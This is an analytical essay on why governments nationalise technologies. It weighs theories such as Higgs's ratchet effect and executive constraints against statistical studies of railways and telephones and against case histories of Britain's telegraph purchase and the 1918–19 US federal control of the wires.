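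In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs examined what happens to government after a crisis, using the United States in both world wars and the Great Depression as his cases. According to its publisher, the Independent Institute, the book argues that a series of national crises wore down the barriers to government growth and left lasting legacies. Higgs called this the ratchet effect. Government expands quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but, as the Mises Institute puts it, "never to the same level as before".

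Higgs thought officials preferred commands to taxes in an emergency because commands hide the cost. If a government pays the market price for a factory's output, taxpayers can see the expense. If it orders the factory to sell at a low price, the owners bear much of the cost and few other people notice. He also thought that people who had lived under emergency controls came to see them as normal, which made full repeal less likely.

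Governments sometimes return the firms they take over. The US government gave telephone companies back to their owners after a year, though Higgs could reply that the legal precedents and public expectations remained. That reply makes the ratchet hard to test. Higgs drew the ratchet as a graph of an "ideal index" of the size of government, but no such index exists, and he insisted that spending figures miss changes in government's scope and power. Anyone testing the claim has to choose particular powers beforehand and check whether governments gave them up.

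War also cannot explain every takeover, since Britain bought its telegraphs in peacetime. Military need does not always require a takeover, because a compulsory order can be enough to secure supplies. Rivalry without fighting is even harder to interpret, because a government that fears a rival wants both to control a technology and to see it improve quickly. The model by Hart and colleagues suggests that state ownership would slow that improvement.

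### The political price of a takeover

The theories so far mostly explain why a government might want a technology. Executive constraints are the limits that legislatures, courts and constitutions place on a head of government, and they affect how difficult or risky it is to take the technology over. A constrained leader may have to win a vote, defend the takeover in court and pay the owners. A leader who ignores these limits may frighten off investors in other industries.

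Suppose a firm is worth £10 billion to its owners. A government would run it less efficiently, so it would be worth only £8 billion in state hands, but officials value control over it at another £1 billion. The government gains £9 billion if it can seize the firm without payment, but loses £1 billion if it must pay the full £10 billion. Compensation therefore prevents takeovers that are worthwhile mainly because the firm is free, but a government that valued control at £5 billion would still go ahead.

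Takeovers without payment should therefore be more common where political constraints on governments are weak. Where those constraints are strong, governments should tend to rely more on regulation, and to have legal authority and pay compensation when they do take over a firm. The US government's control of telephones in 1918 fits this pattern because it rested on a congressional resolution that required compensation.

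Political constraints can also give a government a reason to take something over. According to Engels, Bismarck wanted railway income because parliament controlled other revenue. Constraints also do little to prevent a takeover that the legislature itself wants, as when Parliament authorised the purchase of the British telegraphs. The theory explains the price and procedure of a takeover better than it explains why a government wanted the technology, so it works only in combination with another theory that explains the motive.

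### Galbraith's merger without a purchase

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought ownership was losing its importance. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he argued that advanced technology requires long planning. Ford put its first car on sale in 1903, about a month after the company was founded, but took three and a half years to prepare the Mustang of 1964. A firm that commits money so far ahead cannot leave its prices and sales to chance. Where it cannot manage the risk itself, it needs the state to pay for research, train specialists and guarantee demand.

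Galbraith called the specialists who actually make a large firm's decisions the "technostructure." He thought they and government officials came to share goals such as growth and technical progress. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he saw the line between public and private as blurring or even disappearing. On this view, the state would not need to buy these firms, because the two were already growing together.

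Ralph Miliband, a Marxist political scientist, placed the book among theories in which industrialisation removes all meaningful differences between economic systems. Ellul's theory has a similar tendency, and both are hard to disprove. If a firm counts as merged with the state whenever it is state-owned, supplies the state or advises it, hardly any large firm could be a counterexample.

Galbraith also leaves it unclear whether the government directs large firms or they direct it. The New Republic's *Government and the Corporations*, a largely favourable review, inferred that Americans were ruled by the "nameless and faceless managers" of the largest corporations. That would be closer to companies taking over the state. Testing Galbraith's prediction requires asking whether officials can make a firm do something its managers oppose, and whether large firms in advanced industries depend on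 public money. Intel is a difficult case for him on the second question because its investment is largely private.

### Predictions that evidence can test

Many famous cases don't help us choose between these theories. A national telephone network reaches many people, is expensive to duplicate, cannot be moved and matters in war, so almost every theory predicts a takeover. Cases where the theories make different predictions are more useful. Ellul's argument from cost implies that governments will take over the makers of expensive weapons, while the argument from incomplete contracts implies that they will keep buying from private firms. Likewise, we should expect a government to take over a valuable network in a peaceful country if monopoly is the main cause of takeovers, but not if war is.

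| Theory | When takeovers should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ellul | A technique reaches the whole population or costs more than private owners can raise | Such techniques stay private for decades |
| Engels | Repeated crises concentrate an industry until companies can no longer manage it, with communications and railways first | Highly concentrated industries stay private, or takeovers come before concentration |
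| Natural monopoly | One network is much cheaper than two and regulation works badly | Governments take over competitive industries as often as monopolies |
| Incomplete contracts | Hidden harm is large, needs are hard to specify and innovation matters little | Governments take over fast-changing technologies whose performance they can specify |
| Obsolescing bargain | Owners have sunk their money in assets they cannot move, and local staff can run them | Firms whose value lies in mobile experts are taken over just as often |
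| War and the ratchet | War is under way or close, and some of the new powers outlast it | Takeovers are as common in secure peacetime, or governments give up all their emergency powers |
| Executive constraints | Leaders can act without legislatures, courts or full payment | Uncompensated takeovers are as common under strong constraints as under weak ones |
| Galbraith | Rarely in law, because large firms and the state grow together under private ownership | Large, advanced firms do without state support, or governments often buy them outright |

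## Statistical studies of railways and telephones

Railways offer a good test of these theories because private companies built them in dozens of countries, and only some governments later took them over. The economic historian Dan Bogart collected figures on who owned the track in 35 countries and colonies between 1860 and 1912. He used them in *Nationalizations and the Development of Transport Systems* (working paper 2008, journal article 2009) to study which governments nationalised railways and how the networks grew afterwards.

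Governments nationalised more than 50,000 miles of railway between 1860 and 1910, or around 10% of the miles built by 1910. Over the same period, the privately owned share of the world's track fell from over 70% to about 40%. States therefore gained more track by building new lines than by taking over old ones, so a count of state railways would greatly exaggerate the number of takeovers.

### How Bogart measured nationalisation

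Most of Bogart's figures come from yearbooks of the British Board of Trade, which listed the miles that companies and states owned each year but not the miles that changed hands. Bogart inferred these from falls in private mileage:

miles nationalised in a year = private miles the year before − private miles that year (or zero, if private mileage rose)

In Russia, private railway mileage fell from 9,480 in 1894 to 8,421 in 1895, while state mileage rose from 11,218 to 13,527. Bogart concluded that the state had nationalised about 1,059 miles and built about 1,250 more.

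This method can overstate or understate nationalisation. If a company closes 50 miles of track, the formula counts them as nationalised. If a government buys 100 miles in a year when companies open 150, private mileage rises by 50 and the formula misses the purchase. Bogart checked the larger falls in private mileage against a Board of Trade report on state railways, and many matched known purchases. The formula gives 453 nationalised miles for Belgium in 1898, just after the government had bought three large lines.

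The formula also counts a forced sale and the rescue of a bankrupt line as the same event. Because it is based on legal title, it does not show who controlled a line's operations.

### Which governments nationalised

Bogart first compared 29 countries as they stood in 1910, when 16 had nationalised at least 2% of their track. Countries with French or German civil law, which is based on written codes, were 65 percentage points more likely to have done so than countries with Scandinavian law or common law, in which judges' past rulings carry more weight. Each extra step on a seven-point scale of constraints on the executive lowered the probability of nationalisation by 27 points. A rise of roughly one standard deviation in the military capability of neighbouring countries raised that probability by 67 points.

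These effects are very large for estimates based on 29 countries and eight explanatory variables. The comparison of legal systems is especially fragile, because the averages in the working paper imply that only about three of the countries had common law. When Bogart tried to explain how much of its track each country had nationalised, rather than whether it had nationalised more than 2%, the estimate for executive constraints was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

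Bogart's second test used 981 yearly observations to compare each country with itself in other years, so permanent differences between countries, such as terrain, could not produce the results. It also allowed five years for governments to respond to a change. The table converts his estimates into changes in the share of track nationalised.

| Change | Effect on the share of track nationalised |
|---|---|
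| Neighbours' military capability doubles | +3.5 percentage points |
| Executive constraints rise by one step out of seven | −2.0 points |
| Democracy rises by one point on a scale from −10 to 10 | −0.4 points |
| Population density doubles | −10 points |
| Country is at war | +0.5 points, indistinguishable from zero |
| French or German civil law instead of common law | +0.4 points each year |

These effects are large relative to the average share of track that countries had nationalised, which was 9%. Moving from no executive constraints to the strongest would lower the share by 12 percentage points. But the 981 observations contain much less information than 981 independent ones would, because each year's share includes all the track the country had nationalised in earlier years.

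The results support the theory that political constraints make takeovers harder, but only partly support the theory that war causes them. Takeovers were more likely in countries with strong neighbours but not in countries at war, although countries were at war in only about 3% of the observations. The measure of military capability also includes population, energy use, and iron and steel production, so a strong neighbour in these data may simply be a large industrial one.

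Bogart's working paper concluded that military threats increased the "necessity" of nationalisation, whereas Bogart's 2009 article refers to its "appeal". "Appeal", the weaker word, fits the evidence better. France faced Prussia to the east but left its eastern railways privately owned and nationalised western lines that it thought had military value.

The effect of income depended on how dense the railway network was. Bogart's model predicts that a rich country would have nationalised 1% of its track if it had few railways and 15% if it had many. For a poor country, the figures are 10% with few railways and 12% with many.

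He suggests that governments had two motives. Some rescued failing lines, as when the Brazilian state of São Paulo bought the bankrupt Sorocabana railway in 1905. Others wanted the profits. Prussia's state railways brought in nearly 20% of its government's revenue. The Upper Italy Railway Company was by most accounts Italy's most profitable line when the government nationalised it in 1875. The government had sharply raised the company's taxes over the previous three years, and the historian Albert Schram argues that it did so to get the company into financial trouble and then take it over.

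The profit motive for takeovers fits the theory of the obsolescing bargain. Bogart points out that a government seeking revenue does best to wait while companies pay for construction and traffic builds up, and then take over the finished network. The theory was originally about how governments treat foreign investors, but these governments treated domestic companies the same way.

### Votes, courts and imitation

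In Switzerland, constraints delayed a takeover but did not prevent it. In 1888 the Swiss government dropped a plan to buy one railway company after strong opposition. Three years later parliament approved another purchase, but voters rejected it in a referendum. A larger plan to buy five companies passed by a fairly wide margin in 1898.

The Swiss companies' concessions sent disputes over price to independent arbitrators. In 1896 the government and parliament transferred those disputes to the federal courts. The government later offered an average of 406 francs a share, about 9% below the market price of 445 francs just before the law passed. Bogart takes this as a sign that governments in civil law countries could influence their courts. But voters had also upheld the change to the arbitration rules, so a democracy can weaken owners' protections too.

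Japan's parliament rejected a railway nationalisation bill in 1891 but approved another in 1906, after members shouted and wrestled with each other, and the state bought 17 companies. Bogart uses this struggle to show that legislatures made takeovers harder. However, his data set gives Japan the highest score for constraints on the executive from 1868, more than twenty years before it had a parliament. Errors like this make it harder to estimate how much these constraints affected takeovers.

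Supporters of the Japanese bill often mentioned the profits of Prussia's state railways and expected Japan's to do as well. Such imitation is a problem for any comparison of countries. If Japan nationalised partly because Prussia had, the two decisions are not independent evidence about how military threats or legal systems affect nationalisation, and standard tests understate the margin of error.

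### What happened to the networks

Bogart next examined whether railways grew more slowly after nationalisation. He used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in other countries from the change in countries that nationalised. This removes the effect of anything that slowed railway building everywhere, such as a worldwide financial crisis. It assumes that the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without nationalisation.

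Between two and four years before a large nationalisation, a country's network grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than the average for all countries. In the year of the nationalisation, it grew 4.6 points more slowly. The gap then narrowed, and in the second to fourth years afterwards it was only 0.8 points wider than it had been before the nationalisation, a difference that could be due to chance. Small nationalisations had little visible effect.

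Part of the sudden drop may come from the way Bogart measured nationalisation. When a company closes track, private mileage falls, so his formula records a nationalisation in the year the network shrinks. Growth also began to slow a year before large nationalisations. Companies may have stopped building because they expected to lose their lines, but governments may have stepped in because building had slowed.

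To separate cause from effect, Bogart used two-stage least squares. The first stage uses a country's executive constraints, level of democracy and legal tradition to predict what share of its track it would have nationalised. The second estimates how network growth varied with that predicted share, leaving out differences in nationalisation that slow growth might have caused.

He estimated that nationalising another 13% of a country's track lowered annual growth by about 1.3 percentage points, compared with average growth of 3.8%. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level and depends heavily on the method. A simpler regression without the first stage gave an effect about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

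The two-stage estimate is valid only if the political and legal institutions had no lasting effect on railway building except through nationalisation, once Bogart had controlled for income, borrowing costs and other influences. This is doubtful, because a parliament that made nationalisation difficult might also have encouraged companies to build by making it easier for them to obtain land or raise fares. Bogart's statistical check found no sign of a problem, but such a check can miss one if all the institutions affected building in similar ways.

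Even if nationalisation slowed growth, the public may not have been worse off. Some countries had built more railways than they could support, and their governments might have saved money by stopping construction. But in Brazil, one estimate puts the social return on additional railways as high as 8% a year, so slower building would probably have been a loss.

*A global perspective on railway inefficiency and the rise of state ownership* (Bogart, 2010) used a stochastic frontier model, which estimates the lowest cost at which a railway could have done its work and separates inefficiency from random variation in costs. Inefficiency rose as governments nationalised more lines but fell as they built more of their own. Bogart calculated that, overall, the growth of state ownership made railways more efficient in most countries.

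State ownership alone therefore cannot explain the higher costs after nationalisation. The disruption of a takeover may have raised them, or governments may have bought lines that were already in decline. If disruption was the cause, that is evidence against Ellul's view that a technique works in much the same way after the state takes it over.

### Telephones and the telegraph before them

Around 1900, some European governments ran telephone service as a state monopoly, some let private companies compete, and others gave companies restrictive licences. *Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation* (Wallsten 2005) found that government control depended mainly on the state's earlier involvement in the telegraph.

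None of the theories in the previous section predicts this directly. The explanation may be that a government that ran telegraphs had income to protect, since people who could telephone sent fewer telegrams. It also had offices, engineers and often a legal monopoly that it could extend to telephones. If so, one takeover makes the next more likely, even if the second technology would not have prompted a takeover by itself. But whatever led a state to run telegraphs, such as fear of its neighbours or a strong bureaucracy, could also have led it to run telephones, and the correlation cannot show which explanation is right.

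*Ringing in the 20th Century* (Wallsten 2001), an earlier version of the study, also compared how well state and private telephone systems performed, using data on European countries from 1892 to 1914 and on countries around the world in 1913. After controlling for income per head, Wallsten found that state monopolies had substantially fewer telephones per person than private providers and charged more for long-distance calls. State monopolies also provided worse rural service, although people often defended state ownership as a way to serve the countryside.

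Competition alone does not explain the difference, because Wallsten also found that state monopolies did worse than private ones. A state monopoly could have charged less than a private company and covered the loss from taxes, but these governments apparently did not, perhaps because they wanted the revenue.

Counting telephones may exaggerate the benefits of competition. Where competing networks did not connect, a shop that wanted to reach everyone in town needed two telephones, which raised the count without adding a user. The historian Milton Mueller, cited in *leaders in the early spread of telephone service* (2010), estimated that between about 1904 and 1914 more than 55% of Americans lived in places with two unconnected telephone exchanges. Sweden's competing networks did not connect either.

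Even the threat of a takeover seems to have done harm. There were fewer telephones and higher prices where licences allowed the state to take a company's assets. Bogart suggests that fear of expropriation also discouraged railway companies from building. Reserving the right to seize a network may therefore make it worse, and poor service can then be used to justify a takeover.

*Role of the state in infrastructure provisioning* (Agic and Grove, 2012) describes how the telephone industry began in many different forms and gradually passed into public ownership without competition. If Wallsten is right about performance, governments did not choose the arrangement that gave people the most telephones.

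### Technology, geography and ideology

In *Private and Public Enterprise in Europe*, Millward (2005) argues that historians have exaggerated the importance of political belief as an explanation for these choices. He compares railways, energy and communications in eight western European countries from 1830 to 1990. For each period, he begins with an outside change, such as the arrival of steam railways or long-distance electricity transmission. He then works out how governments were likely to respond, given their geography and the economics of the industry, and compares this with what they did. He uses ideology and culture to explain only the differences that remain.

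Local gas, water and electricity utilities are one of his best examples. German towns took over many of them well before the economists usually given the credit became active. In Britain's growing industrial towns, shopkeepers and businessmen on the councils supported municipal ownership. Historians often credit municipal socialists instead with the spread of town-owned utilities.

By the late 1940s, Italy, Germany and Spain had large state-owned sectors that owed little to socialism. In Britain and France, left-wing parties nationalised coal, railways, electricity and gas between 1945 and 1948, so ideology seems to have mattered more there. Millward argues in response that both governments already had strong control over these industries by the end of the 1930s. Socialists also left nearly all manufacturing privately owned, apart from British steel and Renault, which the French state took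 because it judged the company had collaborated with the Germans.

Millward makes a good case that technology and strategy determined which industries governments controlled. He is less convincing about ownership. Governments can control an industry through regulation without taking it over, so the move to state ownership after 1945 still needs explaining. The election of parties that had promised it is an obvious candidate. Millward's method also favours his conclusion, because he attributes to technology anything that technology and ideology could both explain.

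Millward and Bogart agree that geography was important. European states had potentially hostile neighbours and wanted to control their own railways, airspace and telephones, whereas the United States covered a large area with few internal barriers. But Millward doubts that worldwide regressions reveal much about differences within western Europe. This is a fair objection to Bogart's comparison of 29 countries in 1910, which included Russia, Japan and Brazil, but it applies less to his second test, which compared each country with its own past.

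### Oil and the limits of studying fixed assets

The obsolescing bargain implies that firms whose value lies in their staff are safer from takeovers. Studies of railways and telephone lines cannot test this, because neither can be moved once built. Researchers would need to compare fixed networks with mobile businesses, such as engineering design, in the same countries.

A 2011 study by the economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin extends the evidence beyond networks and beyond 1914. It covers nationalisations of oil companies around the world between 1960 and 2006, and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The result for institutions matches Bogart's, although the industry and period are very different. The effect of prices suggests that governments often wanted the profits, as some did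 with railways. But oil fields, like railways, cannot be moved, so this study also provides no evidence about movable technologies.

### American railways, 1917–1920

The US federal government took over the railways in December 1917, eight months after the country entered the First World War, according to *government takeover of all telephone systems*, a blog article on the later telephone takeover. Nobody would have expected this from Bogart's findings, because the country had common law, strong executive constraints and no powerful hostile neighbour.

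The railway companies kept legal title while federal officials ran the lines. Congress guaranteed the owners a yearly payment based on their earnings before the takeover, and the government returned the railways on 1 March 1920. Constraints on the executive did not stop the takeover, but they help explain why it was temporary and why the owners received compensation.

Even if Bogart's data had continued to 1920, his formula would have shown no nationalisation here, because the companies owned the track throughout. This could be one reason he found no effect of war.

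The government gave up the power to run the lines when it returned them, which is evidence against a simple version of the ratchet effect. But it did not go back to its earlier policy on prices. Bogart (2018), in *Clio on speed*, a survey of research on transport history, describes a study by Giovanni Federico and Paul Sharp of what followed the Transportation Act of 1920. Regulators had generally favoured competition before the Act, but they now kept railway rates high and protected the companies from the growing trucking industry. Bogart thinks this was probably because the companies lobbied for high rates. State intervention in the railways therefore continued after the war, but it largely benefited their private owners.

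## Case history: telegraph, telephone and radio

Britain bought its telegraphs in peacetime and kept them in public hands for more than a century. The US government took control of radio, telegraphs and telephones during the First World War and had given them all back by 1920. The two countries had similar equipment and similar complaints about private companies, so technology alone cannot explain why only Britain's takeover lasted.

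### Britain buys the telegraphs

British companies began building telegraphs in the late 1830s, mainly for the railways, and laid most of their lines beside the tracks. In 1861 a newcomer, the United Kingdom Telegraph Company, began charging one shilling (a twentieth of a pound) for twenty words over any distance. Its two large rivals had to match that price wherever they competed with it. The newcomer paid no dividend in four years, and in 1865 the three companies agreed on a common tariff that rose to two shillings beyond 200 miles.

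Chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, had been asking the state to buy the telegraphs since 1856. Meyer, an American economist hostile to public ownership, writes in *The British State Telegraphs* (1907) that the joint price rise made them campaign harder. Natural monopoly theory predicts price wars that end in agreements, as this one did. But when the Post Office looked for wasteful duplication, it could identify only about 2,000 redundant miles of line out of 16,000.

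In September 1865 the Postmaster General asked one of his senior officials, Frank Scudamore, to find out whether the Post Office could run the telegraphs. Scudamore liked to expand the Post Office's business. *Frank Ives Scudamore and the Post Office Telegraphs* (1980) recounts that he complained in 1861 that the new Post Office savings bank was growing too slowly, and that he later proposed cutting the interest on new deposits at rival banks to "accelerate their extinction."

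In 1866 Scudamore recommended that the government buy the telegraph companies. He reported that the companies charged too much, delivered messages late and put their offices too far from town centres, and that many places had no service. He also reported that Belgians sent one telegram for every 37 letters and the Swiss one for every 69, while the British sent one for every 121.

Meyer points out that the British wrote far more letters, about 25 per person each year, against 10 in Switzerland and 5 in Belgium. He counts one telegram for every 5.3 people in Britain, 4.25 in Belgium and 3.75 in Switzerland. The two sets of figures are not fully consistent, because the letter figures imply that the British sent the most telegrams per person. On either calculation, Britain was not nearly as far behind as Scudamore's comparison suggested.

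As an alternative, the companies offered to merge and let Parliament cap their charges. They would be able to raise dividends above a set limit only if they also cut prices. Some gas and water companies already worked under similar rules. Parliament could therefore have regulated the telegraph companies, but it chose to buy them. Natural monopoly theory does not determine which option is better.

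Politics explains much of that choice. Newspapers depended on the companies to transmit news and resented them. *Frank Ives Scudamore and the Post Office Telegraphs* reproduces a parliamentary agent's tally of petitions, which lists 297 in favour of nationalisation from the press, 64 from public bodies and 32 from chambers of commerce. Most of the petitions against it came from shareholders. Both main parties had committed to buying the companies before anyone had examined Scudamore's figures closely, and Disraeli's Conservative government wanted a result before the general election of 1868. It passed the first Telegraph Act that year, and Gladstone's Liberals passed the second in 1869. This supports Ellul's claim that governments with different doctrines take over the same techniques, although in this case the Liberals thought it was too late to withdraw.

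### What the telegraphs cost

The government first offered the companies the money they had invested, about £2.3 million, plus allowances for future profits and for the compulsory sale. The companies refused, and eventually accepted twenty times their annual profit. Before talk of a state purchase pushed up the price, investors had never valued shares in the largest company, the Electric and International, at more than fourteen times the dividend. But profits were growing quickly, and ministers reckoned that by the time of the transfer in 1870 the price was less than seventeen times current profits.

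The railway companies did even better. Most telegraph poles stood on railway land, under leases with an average of almost 24 years left. Once these expired, the railways could have demanded higher rents or started their own telegraph businesses. Scudamore did not know the terms of the leases when the House of Commons gave the bill its second reading. The government then promised to pay the railways for giving up these rights and left arbitrators to set the amount.

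These agreements also won over the bill's best-informed critics. The banker George Goschen, who sat on the committee examining it, complained that opponents had turned into "warm supporters" during the inquiry, so he and another member had to cross-examine the witnesses themselves. Limits on executive power are supposed to protect owners from seizure. Here the owners' influence in Parliament seems to have got them paid well above the market price.

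The table compares the estimate that ministers gave Parliament in 1869 with the eventual cost. It combines figures from Meyer, converted at five dollars to the pound, with those in *Frank Ives Scudamore and the Post Office Telegraphs*.

| Item | Estimate in 1869 | Eventual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph companies | £5.7m | £5.8m |
| Railway companies' rights | £0.7m | about £2.0m |
| Rearranging and extending the network | £0.3m | £2.1m |
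| Lump sums in place of pensions | not included | £0.9m |
| Total | £6.7m | £10.9m |

Almost none of the overrun came from the price of the companies. Scudamore had assumed each new telegraph office would need about three-quarters of a mile of new line, but the Post Office had to build some 3,000 miles for just over 1,000 offices. About £0.5 million of the spending on the network went on repairs the companies had neglected while they waited for the sale.

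Scudamore was right about demand. The Post Office restored the flat shilling rate, and traffic rose from about 6.5 million messages in 1869 to 19.3 million in 1874–75. When officials checked 7,000 telegrams in 1872, they found that customers had paid about half what the companies would have charged.

He was badly wrong about profit. He had told Parliament that running costs would take 51% to 56% of revenue, but up to 1901 they averaged more than 92%. In 1900–01 the telegraphs lost £237,641, not counting £294,860 in interest on the purchase debt. By March 1906 the government had paid about £4.5 million in interest that telegraph earnings had not covered.

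Meyer blames Parliament more than the purchase price. In 1880–81 the telegraphs earned enough to cover the interest on all the money invested in them. The House of Commons then overruled the government and cut the basic charge to sixpence for twelve words. Telegraph clerks, who could vote and were well organised, pressed MPs for higher pay and often got it. Newspapers also kept a very low rate for press messages. A private company would have found it easier to refuse these demands.

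Nationalisation was partly meant to make telegrams cheap, so a loss that paid for a wider service was not necessarily a waste. In 1873 Scudamore wrote that he had always put the social and commercial benefits first and profits second. But the promise of profit had helped to win over Parliament, and by then the promised profits had not appeared. The economist W. S. Jevons, once a keen supporter of nationalisation, complained in 1875 that much of the new traffic was trivial, such as men telegraphing for a clean pocket handkerchief.

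### British telephones, 1880 to 1984

The Telegraph Act of 1869 gave the Post Office a monopoly on most inland telegrams, seven years before Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone. In December 1880 a court ruled, in a case against the Edison Telephone Company of London, that a telephone was a telegraph under the Act. The telegraph takeover had therefore given the state legal control of telephones too. Wallsten's statistics suggest that state telegraphs led to state telephones across Europe, and this is one way that could have happened.

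The Post Office at first used its monopoly to license private telephone companies in return for a tenth of their receipts. The largest, the National Telephone Company, paid it about £1.7 million between 1892 and 1906, according to Meyer's figures. In 1892 the government decided to buy the company's trunk lines, which linked towns, and completed the purchase in 1896. The company kept most of the local exchanges until its licence ran out at the end of 1911, and the Post Office took them over on 1 January 1912.

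The state paid about £12.5 million, well below the roughly £21 million the company had claimed. Under a 1905 agreement, the price covered the plant but not future profits, because the company had no right to profits once its licence ended. The telegraph companies had no expiring licences and sold on far better terms. As with the railways Bogart studied, private investors paid to expand the network and the government later took it over.

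Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, attribute Britain's telephone takeover to the Post Office's fear of losing revenue and to business customers' complaints about the private service. The passage they quote in support is about telegrams, but the motive is plausible for telephones too. They also note that the Post Office cut prices soon after the takeover, which impressed American supporters of public ownership.

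Public ownership lasted 72 years. In 1981 Parliament split British Telecom (BT) from the Post Office, and the next year the government licensed a competitor, Mercury. In November 1984 it sold just over half of BT's shares, and it sold most of the rest in 1991 and 1993. Margaret Thatcher's government believed in private ownership, but it also wanted to keep BT's debts out of public borrowing. BT needed a great deal of money for digital exchanges, and anything it borrowed as a state corporation counted as public borrowing. New transmission equipment had also made a rival long-distance network affordable, so the natural monopoly argument for a single owner was weaker than in 1912.

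### American proposals before the war

The US Congress gave Samuel Morse $30,000 to build the country's first telegraph line, between Washington and Baltimore, and he sent a message along it in May 1844. Morse offered the government his patent for $100,000. The Postmaster General recommended public ownership in 1845 and 1846, but Congress left the industry to private companies.

An Act of 1866 gave the US government an option to buy the telegraph companies at a price set by five independent appraisers. Janson and Yoo describe this as a five-year option that expired in 1871. Albert Burleson, Postmaster General under Woodrow Wilson, read it as an option that opened after five years and never closed. The Act's wording supports his reading, because it allowed a purchase "at any time after the expiration of five years". If he was correct, the government had the legal right to buy the telegraphs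 for half a century and never used it.

By 1914 members of Congress had introduced more than seventy bills for a postal telegraph, and committees had reported favourably on the idea sixteen times. The best chance came in 1871 and 1872, soon after the British purchase, when President Grant supported a takeover. Congress could not agree on either a takeover or a rival plan to give the whole industry to one private company with special privileges. Forty years later President Taft rejected his Postmaster General's takeover proposal because he saw no evidence that officials would run the telegraphs more cheaply.

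The question of nationalisation arose again with the telephone. Competitors had entered the market from 1894, and by 1907 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) had only about half of the country's telephones. Under its new president, Theodore Vail, it began buying up its rivals. In October 1913 The New York Times reported that Wilson's administration was secretly preparing to nationalise the wires. That December AT&T settled an antitrust dispute through the Kingsbury Commitment, named after one of its vice presidents. AT&T promised to stop buying competitors, sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union and let independent companies use its long-distance lines.

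According to Janson and Yoo, this settlement turned Wilson's attention away from public ownership. Wilson had also written that regulation was usually better than ownership, even for monopolies. In January 1914 Burleson nevertheless sent the Senate a report of nearly 150 pages in favour of buying both systems, and he repeated the case in his annual reports.

### A year of federal control

The United States entered the war in April 1917, but the government left telephones and telegraphs in private hands for another fifteen months. The threat of a strike by telegraph operators at Western Union finally moved Congress to act. In July 1918 a House committee heard from just three witnesses, Burleson and the Secretaries of War and the Navy, all known to favour permanent public ownership. They warned of spies and a strike that could paralyse military communications. The House passed the resolution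 by 222 votes to 4 after its supporters produced a letter from Wilson.

Wilson had assured Congress that he would use the power only if there was a telegraph strike. The union called off its strike at the government's request, but he took over the wires anyway, effective at midnight on 31 July.

Burleson had wanted a government takeover for years, mainly for reasons that did not depend on the war. On 29 November 1918, eighteen days after the armistice, he drafted a message for Wilson to send to Congress. *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* (Burleson, 1918) urged Congress to buy the systems outright. It argued that other leading countries already owned theirs, that rival companies ran three or four lines of poles along the same road, and that many people had to pay for two telephones. Burleson valued the companies at nearly $1.8 billion and thought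 the government could pay this off in about 25 years, because it could borrow more cheaply than they could.

The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson told every manager and operator to stay in their jobs. In December he handed daily operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. His contract with AT&T maintained the company's dividend of $8 a share and covered its taxes, depreciation and losses. Janson and Yoo conclude that the government guaranteed AT&T its previous return and took on all the risk.

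These terms raise a fair question about whether the Post Office or AT&T controlled telephone policy. AT&T's Nathan Kingsbury later testified that Burleson had not interfered in the company's operations. But Burleson rarely had reason to interfere, because he and Vail both wanted a single national system. His treatment of a company that resisted is better evidence of his power to direct the industry. When the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its Atlantic cables with Western Union's, Burleson removed its officers and directors and put his own man in charge.

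Burleson ordered competing telephone companies to draw up merger plans, and he approved 34 mergers. Janson and Yoo consider this a neglected cause of AT&T's return to dominance, which gave it 80% of the market by 1934. Their own figures suggest a smaller role. AT&T's purchases of telephone lines had begun to rise in 1917, when independent companies were themselves looking for buyers, and a 1921 law permanently lifted antitrust limits on telephone mergers.

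They also doubt that the telephone was a natural monopoly at the time. Operators connected calls by hand, and one operator could reach only about 10,000 lines, so a growing city needed more exchanges and expensive cables between them. Data from 1916 show that larger companies had higher costs per telephone. This is good evidence that size did not make telephones cheaper, but it does not settle whether two companies could have served the same town as cheaply as one. The largest companies also served the largest cities, where each customer could call many more people.

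### Rates, strikes and the return of the wires

Supporters of public ownership had promised lower prices. Within a month Burleson introduced an installation charge of $5 to $15, which AT&T had wanted for years. He then raised long-distance rates by 20% and approved higher local rates. The increases totaled roughly $50 million. State regulators won injunctions in ten states, but the Supreme Court upheld the increases in June 1919. The government still owed the companies just over $13 million to cover its losses.

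The labour conflict that had helped to justify the takeover got worse. Burleson thought that government employees had no right to strike and that no outside organisation should speak for them. In April 1919 telephone operators walked out across much of New England. Burleson told Wilson that meeting their demands across the whole country would cost the industry more than $50 million a year.

By early summer 1919 almost nobody with influence wanted federal control to continue. In May, after obtaining the higher rates, the companies had asked for their property back. State regulators wanted their powers over local prices restored, and the head of the Western Union employees' association said workers preferred private control. In June Congress passed a bill to return the wires. Wilson signed it on 11 July, and federal control ended on 31 July.

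### Why the government let go

Janson and Yoo give several reasons for the return. The government had justified the takeover as a war measure, so it lost its main argument when the fighting stopped. Burleson had alienated customers, unions and state regulators. They also conclude more generally that governments struggle to run an industry that is changing quickly and needs constant investment.

The end of the war raised the question of whether to end federal control of the wires, and Congress chose to end it in 1919, though the law did not require it to act then. Control was to end automatically only when the peace treaty had been ratified. The Senate later rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not formally end the war until July 1921. If Congress had done nothing, Burleson could have kept the wires until he left office in March 1921.

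The Republicans' winning control of Congress in November 1918 probably made the return of the wires happen sooner but did not decide whether it would happen. Democrats still ran the outgoing House in January 1919, when most members of its postal committee already wanted to return the wires by the end of the year.

The argument from technical change is the weakest. Witnesses at the 1919 hearings talked mostly about wartime inflation. Kingsbury said wages had risen by about 50%, the price of copper had doubled by 1917, and rates had not kept up. Congress also returned the railways, whose technology was mature. European governments kept their telephones through the same technical changes and much bigger ones later.

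The need for capital is a more convincing explanation. Each new telephone required about $150 of investment, and AT&T installed 168,000 in the first three months of 1919. A government with heavy war debts had good reason to let private investors provide that money, even if it could borrow at lower rates than they could.

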